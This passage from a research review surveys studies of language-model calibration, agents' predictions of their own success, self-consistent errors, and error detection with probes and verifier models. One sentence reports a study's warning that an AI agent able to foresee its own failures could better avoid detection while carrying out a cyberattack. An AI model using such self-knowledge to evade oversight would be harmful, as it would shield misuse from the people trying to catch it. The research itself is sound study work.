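The studies also differ in how they treat abstention. Zeng and colleagues let the models decline to answer and calculated ECE only on the questions they attempted. Across the two sets, the Qwen instruct model declined 2,492 questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76 and Skywork declined 63. When the two reasoning models answered questions that the instruct model had declined, they got fewer than 4% right, compared with about 17% on the questions that all three attempted. Most of the questions that the instruct model declined were therefore ones that the reasoning models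 attempted and got wrong. If R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence on these questions was about 75%.

DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 even on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515. Its accuracy was only eight points higher, so its average confidence must have been about 11 points lower. AUROC was almost the same (0.705 against 0.695), so R1 was less confident but not much better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers.

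### Asking a model to review its own reasoning

Such comparisons can reverse when a model answers first and assesses its confidence in a second turn. When Zeng and colleagues used a prompt of this kind, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3's 0.500 under the same prompt.

Mei and colleagues found the opposite effect in the same model on the same benchmark, but their most effective prompts asked the model to look for flaws. They passed a model's reasoning to a fresh session of that model. One prompt asked only how likely the answer was to be right, a second asked the model to identify flaws first, and a third did the same but hid the original confidence. In one example, a model had dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. After noting that the date rested on rough biographical guesses, it lowered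 its confidence to 20%.

Averaged over three models, the neutral prompt raised ECE on SimpleQA and the two critical prompts lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, giving nearly twice as many answers with 90% to 95% confidence. Since most answers to SimpleQA are wrong, the lower ECE could come from a general drop in confidence rather than from the models detecting their mistakes.

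### Predicting success before starting

An agent's estimate of its own success is often useful only if it comes before the work, when the user can still give the task to someone else. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such estimates in three experiments. The first used 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families were warned that failure would have serious consequences, then estimated their chance of solving each task without attempting it. They attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

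Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception. As general capability increased, its overconfidence fell and its AUROC apparently rose. However, its AUROC started low, and most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models on this measure.

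### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model had to decide whether to attempt coding tasks based on its chances of success. It received nine offers in sequence, each for one task. It could decline, or accept and earn a dollar for a correct program or lose a dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in its context, and its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences per model, covering every possible order of feasible and infeasible tasks, so half the tasks were feasible overall. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every offer.

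GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but their AUROC rose only slightly. More capable models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still predicted success on more than half the tasks.

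Accepting fewer contracts raises profit only if the model can already distinguish feasible contracts from infeasible ones to some degree, because declining half of them at random would still earn nothing. Suppose a model sees 100 contracts, 50 of them feasible. It gives 90% confidence to 35 feasible and 15 infeasible contracts, and 80% to the other 15 feasible and 35 infeasible ones, so its AUROC is 0.70. If it accepts anything above 75%, it takes all 100 contracts and earns nothing. If, after some failures, it lowers every estimate by ten points, it accepts only the first group and earns 35 − 15 = 20 dollars. Its AUROC is still 0.70, and perfect discrimination would have earned 50 dollars.

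A similar mechanism explains how modest falls in confidence produced large falls in acceptance. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions followed a fairly consistent confidence threshold. If $w$ is the profit so far and $u$ the value the model places on it, the model is indifferent at the confidence $p$ where

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If a lost dollar matters more than a gained one, the threshold $p$ is above 50%. The models were risk-averse in this sense, so a small drop in confidence could push their estimated chance of success below the threshold on many contracts. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but those estimates were too high.

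The results distinguish between improving an agent's discrimination and making better use of the discrimination it already has. Better calibration, or just a stricter threshold, can do only the second. The experiment provides less evidence about whether models know their own particular abilities. For most of the models, the feasible tasks were ones that every model had solved and the infeasible tasks were ones that every model had failed, so a model could do well by judging general difficulty.

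Barkan and colleagues add that better self-knowledge would make some misuse easier. For example, an agent carrying out a cyberattack is harder to catch if it can avoid actions that are likely to fail.

### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real problem in a software repository. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its solution.

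Only four of the ten agents discriminated significantly better after finishing the task than after the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first their confidence rose faster on the tasks they would solve, which raised AUROC. Later their confidence on the tasks they would fail caught up, and AUROC dropped below its starting level. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they reviewed the finished work.

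The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse. GPT-4o, the weakest model on these tasks, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### Agents from 2026

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication and used somewhat newer models, which have also been superseded. Agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark. Separate agents running the same model then estimated the chance of success. They could read the files but not run tests. Some saw only the task, some reviewed the finished change, and some were told to look for bugs before estimating. The table lists these conditions in that order.

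| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 73%, 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 77%, 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 61%, 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents tell successes from failures. AUROC was lower after ordinary review than before the work began for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer, while an agent that sees only the task has to think about how hard it is.

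Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, a uniform shift that simple rescaling could also achieve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests some ability to detect failures, but neither difference was statistically significant. With ordinary review, 72% of failed attempts received at least 70% confidence. Looking for bugs reduced that share to 45%, so a user who checked only low-confidence work would still miss many failures.

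Estimates made partway through the work show that calibration alone can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% when a quarter of the steps were complete to 37% at the halfway point. ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19, but AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because the agent had become more doubtful about nearly all attempts, including those that would succeed. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude models became more confident as they worked, but they were judging their own progress, whereas a separate agent made the estimates here.

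Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that more recent models also overestimate their results. They tested agents built on three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, on tasks in astrophysics and genomics. The agents had to find a specialist scientific model and write the code to run it, and some also predicted their score. The smallest Qwen model was the most overconfident, while the other two were about equal. Letting the models reason made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model, although it scored lower overall.

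Detailed task instructions sharply reduced the gap between the agents' predicted and actual scores. Telling the agents to verify their work did not, but giving them a tool that scored their answers did, as expected, since the tool supplied the number they had to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats calibration and discrimination as separate parts of an agent's predictability. Wiedmann and colleagues report only the average gap, which does not show whether the agents could recognise their worse runs.

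The agents showed a more basic failure of self-knowledge on one task, a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions. The Qwen model could get 97% right by itself and the specialist model got 67%, but the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%.

Their repeated runs also suggest a limit on how well any early estimate can separate successes from failures. When they ran the same configuration five times, the agent finished in some runs but not others in 42% of configurations. Even a perfect estimate made at the start can't tell those runs apart. A low AUROC before the work begins therefore doesn't always mean poor self-knowledge, though variation between runs is a weaker explanation for poor estimates made well into a failing attempt.

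### Training agents to foresee failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make such predictions. The agent did text-based household tasks, played text adventures and shopped in a simulated online store. With each action, it stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. As in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward included a Brier-score term, which here compared each stated confidence with the attempt's outcome.

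On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in the household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shop. Much of this gain could come from failed attempts tending to run longer. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's were close to chance.

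In live household tasks, training reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 and raised AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10, without lowering the success rate. The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between these two abilities in mathematics, although their reinforcement-trained model was better at ranking attempts than questions.

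## Errors that the model's own confidence does not reveal

AUROC tends to rise as models become more capable, but even when it is high, confidence may not distinguish some errors from right answers. Suppose a signal ranks three-quarters of a model's errors below every right answer, while the other quarter have the same confidence as the right answers. The AUROC is 0.875, but the signal doesn't help a user find that last quarter.

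Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, are the clearest example of errors that its confidence does not reveal. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted them in nine instruct models, five from Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset.

Tan and colleagues took each model's most likely answer to a prompt, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. As the models grew, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

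Even if the number of such errors stays the same as models grow, large and small models may make them on different questions. A larger model may learn some answers that a smaller one always got wrong, but consistently give the same wrong answer to other questions where the smaller one's answers varied.

The low temperature probably inflates the count at every model size. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer 80% probability and the right answer 20%. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be wrong about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 94%, and all 15 samples would be wrong about 40% of the time. The count may therefore include some errors about which the model was uncertain.

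Wrong reference answers could also keep the count of self-consistent errors from falling, because a model that knows the true answer would give it every time and be marked wrong. They probably explain little here, because two strong models should often agree on the true answer when the reference is wrong, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

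### How well different signals find repeated errors

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors by four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent errors, each with the same numbers of right and wrong answers. They tested three of the usual confidence signals and also trained probes, in this case small neural networks that predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

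| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Of the three ordinary signals, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since entropy is close to zero when all the samples agree. The AUROC could fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which gives them higher entropy than self-consistent errors.

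The results for the other signals are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use those signals to sort the errors. Average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56 for token probability and from 0.79 to 0.66 for P(True). On average, both kinds of probe detected self-consistent errors better than these signals. Probes trained on the same dataset averaged 0.81, so a model's activations contain some evidence of these errors that its samples don't show. But probes need labelled answers for training, and they did worse on questions from the other dataset.

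### An invented example

Suppose a small model makes 400 errors in 1,000 answers, a large model makes 150, and 100 of each model's errors are self-consistent. These invented numbers follow the trend that Tan and colleagues found. Suppose a reviewer samples each question several times and checks every answer that varies.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 400 | 150 |
| Inconsistent errors, which the reviewer catches | 300 | 50 |
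| Self-consistent errors, which the reviewer misses | 100 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 33% |
| Share of errors missed | 25% | 67% |

The number of missed errors, which matters most for limiting harm, is 100 for both models. Switching to the large model would remove 250 errors if there were no review. With review, the switch greatly reduces the reviewer's work, but just as many errors reach the reader.

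The share of errors that review misses matters to anyone who uses review to estimate the total number of errors. An auditor might find that review catches 75% of the small model's errors and assume the same rate for the large model. After seeing 50 caught errors from the large model, the auditor would estimate a total of about 67, but the true total is 150.

Someone reading a single unreviewed answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. If right answers never varied, 100 of the small model's 700 unreviewed answers would be wrong (14%), compared with 100 of the large model's 950 (11%). The large model's consistent answers would be slightly more likely to be right, even though checking consistency catches a much smaller share of its errors.

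### Post-training and reasoning

Tan and colleagues tested only instruct models, so their trend may not hold for base models. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. When the researchers drew ten more samples for each confident error from the post-trained models, all ten repeated the same invented name for 68.4% of the errors, as the theory of reward training predicts.

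Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off, which keeps the parameters the same. The models had 8 and 32 billion parameters and answered each question eight times, on five benchmarks of mathematics and difficult multiple-choice questions. If $n$ of the answers to a question are wrong and $n_a$ of those give the particular answer $a$, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

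$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of five wrong answers are identical, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, which gives a score of 0.6. Thinking raised the average score in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The average also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that the model got wrong at least twice with thinking and at least twice without it.

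Thinking also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. As with the larger models in Tan and colleagues' study, errors were rarer but harder to spot from disagreement among samples. The AUROC of sample consistency was slightly lower with thinking on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it was 0.92 with thinking and 0.95 without.

Size did not have the same effect in this experiment. With thinking off, the 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched less often than the 8-billion-parameter model's on all five benchmarks. With thinking on, they matched less often on three and more often on two. The two models got different questions wrong, so the comparison is not a clean test, but the results suggest that the trend Tan and colleagues found on factual questions doesn't extend to every kind of task.

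Althoubi weighted the samples' votes by other confidence signals, such as token probability, response length and the number of hedging words, and by a trained combination of signals. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no weighting was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### High agreement at equal accuracy

Comparing GPT-4.1 with its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, helps separate agreement from accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. On the same GPQA questions, the most common answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini.

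GPT-4.1 was more consistent than mini. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for mini. Among these high-agreement answers, 48% of GPT-4.1's and 36% of mini's were wrong. Roughly 70% of GPT-4.1's errors therefore had high agreement, compared with less than half of mini's. The participants did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using recorded model versions and again found higher agreement at equal accuracy.

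*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models with similar benchmark performance, those that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict vulnerability on that concept. The result may help people choose between models, but not decide which of one model's answers to check.

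### Errors that depend on the prompt

Repeated samples normally use the same prompt, so a model can appear certain of an answer that it would change if the question were presented differently. In Ding's data, some of the agreement between samples depended on the answer's position among the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for mini.

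Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. They selected factual questions the model got right six times out of six, then put each question in a new context. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, were taking a test, and the prompt contained small spelling mistakes and encouraged guessing.

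Between 10% and 40% of the answers that became wrong had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training made this worse. About 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A larger model did not help either, since errors in Gemma 2 27B had confidence similar to or slightly higher than errors in the 9-billion-parameter version.

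The percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would cause mistakes. But for the Llama base model on TriviaQA, high-probability errors recurred across the two contexts more often than chance would predict. The two sets of errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen sets.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) followed up in *HACK* by training probes specifically to find confident errors on questions the model could answer. These probes did only 1% to 5% better than existing general methods. Asking the question in several ways may be a more practical check, because the model had already answered a plain version correctly. This won't expose a wrong answer that the model gives however the question is worded.

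### Stated confidence and commitment

A model that rates its own answer can reconsider it, so stated confidence could in principle expose errors that repeated sampling misses. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence mostly measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step that they did not know about beforehand, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

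Kumaran calculated how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model kept from those it withheld. The difference is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{kept or withheld}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{right or wrong}}$$

For stated confidence, $\Delta$ averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, and was positive in 15 of the 16 that used reasoning models. For token probability, $\Delta$ was close to zero.

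A positive difference can arise even if stated confidence contains only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds answers below some confidence threshold, its confidence will predict the choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

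The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same imbalance. Using activations from just after the model answered, before it saw the prompt about withholding, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would withhold its answer. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

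Commitment is still useful evidence, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But a model is likely to be strongly committed to an error that it repeats in every sample, and its stated confidence would then be high. Kumaran did not test such errors separately. Results from Yax and colleagues also suggest that repeated errors would get high confidence, because the confidence they trained followed consistency more than accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

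### Intermittent failures on easy tasks

The strongest models also make errors that repetition does reveal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones. One prompt pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

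The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, and they solved every family at least once in four tries. On the stricter test of solving the whole family every time, they averaged only 85.8%. They could do the tasks, so their failures were mostly intermittent.

To pass a family on the stricter test, a model must answer each of four prompts correctly four times, for 16 right answers in total. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the models would pass only about 61% of the families. The actual figure is much higher because the errors were concentrated in about one family in seven. Within those families, roughly 21% of the answers must have been wrong, so the models were still right most of the time. A user who asked the same question again would often get a different answer and could see that one of them might be wrong.

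The benchmark probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The test also relies heavily on images, while Tan and colleagues used only text. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these errors included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

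### Does difficulty explain the difference?

Perhaps models slip occasionally on easy tasks, which they know how to do, and repeat the same error on hard questions, where they lack the knowledge. However, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found almost the opposite trend as models grew. They divided error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

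$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Incoherence is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer. Under the squared-error version of this measure, a model that is right in 80% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 20% has an incoherence of 0.8. The occasional failures on Humanity's First Exam would therefore count as highly incoherent.

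Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, drawing at least 30 samples per question. They measured difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

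Errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent as models grew larger, while the strongest models' errors on easy visual and symbolic tasks were intermittent, so difficulty alone doesn't reconcile the studies. The number of steps in which something can go wrong may explain the difference better. A model that has learned a false fact can recall it in a single step, and so repeat it every time. Counting objects or working through a long problem takes many steps, and the model may slip at a different one in each run.

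Another result from Hägele and colleagues supports this. When they divided the samples for each GPQA question by length, the longer half were much more incoherent but similarly accurate. Coding agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions. Althoubi found that thinking makes wrong answers match more often. This seems to conflict with the results from Hägele and colleagues, but they compared longer and shorter reasoning, whereas Althoubi compared thinking with no thinking.

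The studies also differed in what they varied between samples. Hägele and colleagues changed the solved examples in the prompt for every MMLU sample, while Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed. An error that depends on one prompt would therefore look inconsistent in Hägele's test but self-consistent in Tan's. None of these studies compared factual recall with multi-step tasks at the same difficulty and with the same sampling method, so the explanation based on steps remains a hypothesis.

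### Checking answers with a second model

A second model may not share the first one's false beliefs. Tan and colleagues had another model, the verifier, read each question and answer, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. They then combined its score $s_V$ with the score $s_M$ from the probe on the original model:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other one. These scores are still lower than the 0.91 and 0.89 that the original probes alone reached on inconsistent errors. The method takes little compute to run because the verifier reads the answer only once.

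Some of the gain may come from the verifier simply knowing more. In the main experiment, every verifier was larger than the model it checked. Tan and colleagues also tried several verifiers for Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ:

| Verifier | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 |

The small verifiers added only 0.01 to 0.02. This matters for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to check them. But the verifier may not need to be much larger if it comes from another developer. When Qwen2.5 14B checked Mistral 12B, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.08 on SciQ and 0.03 on TriviaQA, with probes trained on the same dataset.

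A simpler check is to compare the two models' answers. In the invented example, if the second model repeated only 9.6% of the large model's 100 self-consistent errors, disagreement could expose about 90 of them. The reviewer would also have to read the large model's correct answers whenever the second model got the question wrong.

The overlap can be much larger than 9.6%. In an exploratory test on 46 GPQA questions, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be due to chance. Agreement within each model was also usually high on the shared errors.

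These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not directly comparable with the 9.6%. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as its accuracy suggests, Opus repeated about a quarter of GPT-4.1's errors and Sonnet about 40%. Multiple choice makes matches more likely because there are only three wrong options. Some matches may also come from faults in the test. All four models were wrong on six questions, and on one of these they all chose D where the reference answer was B.
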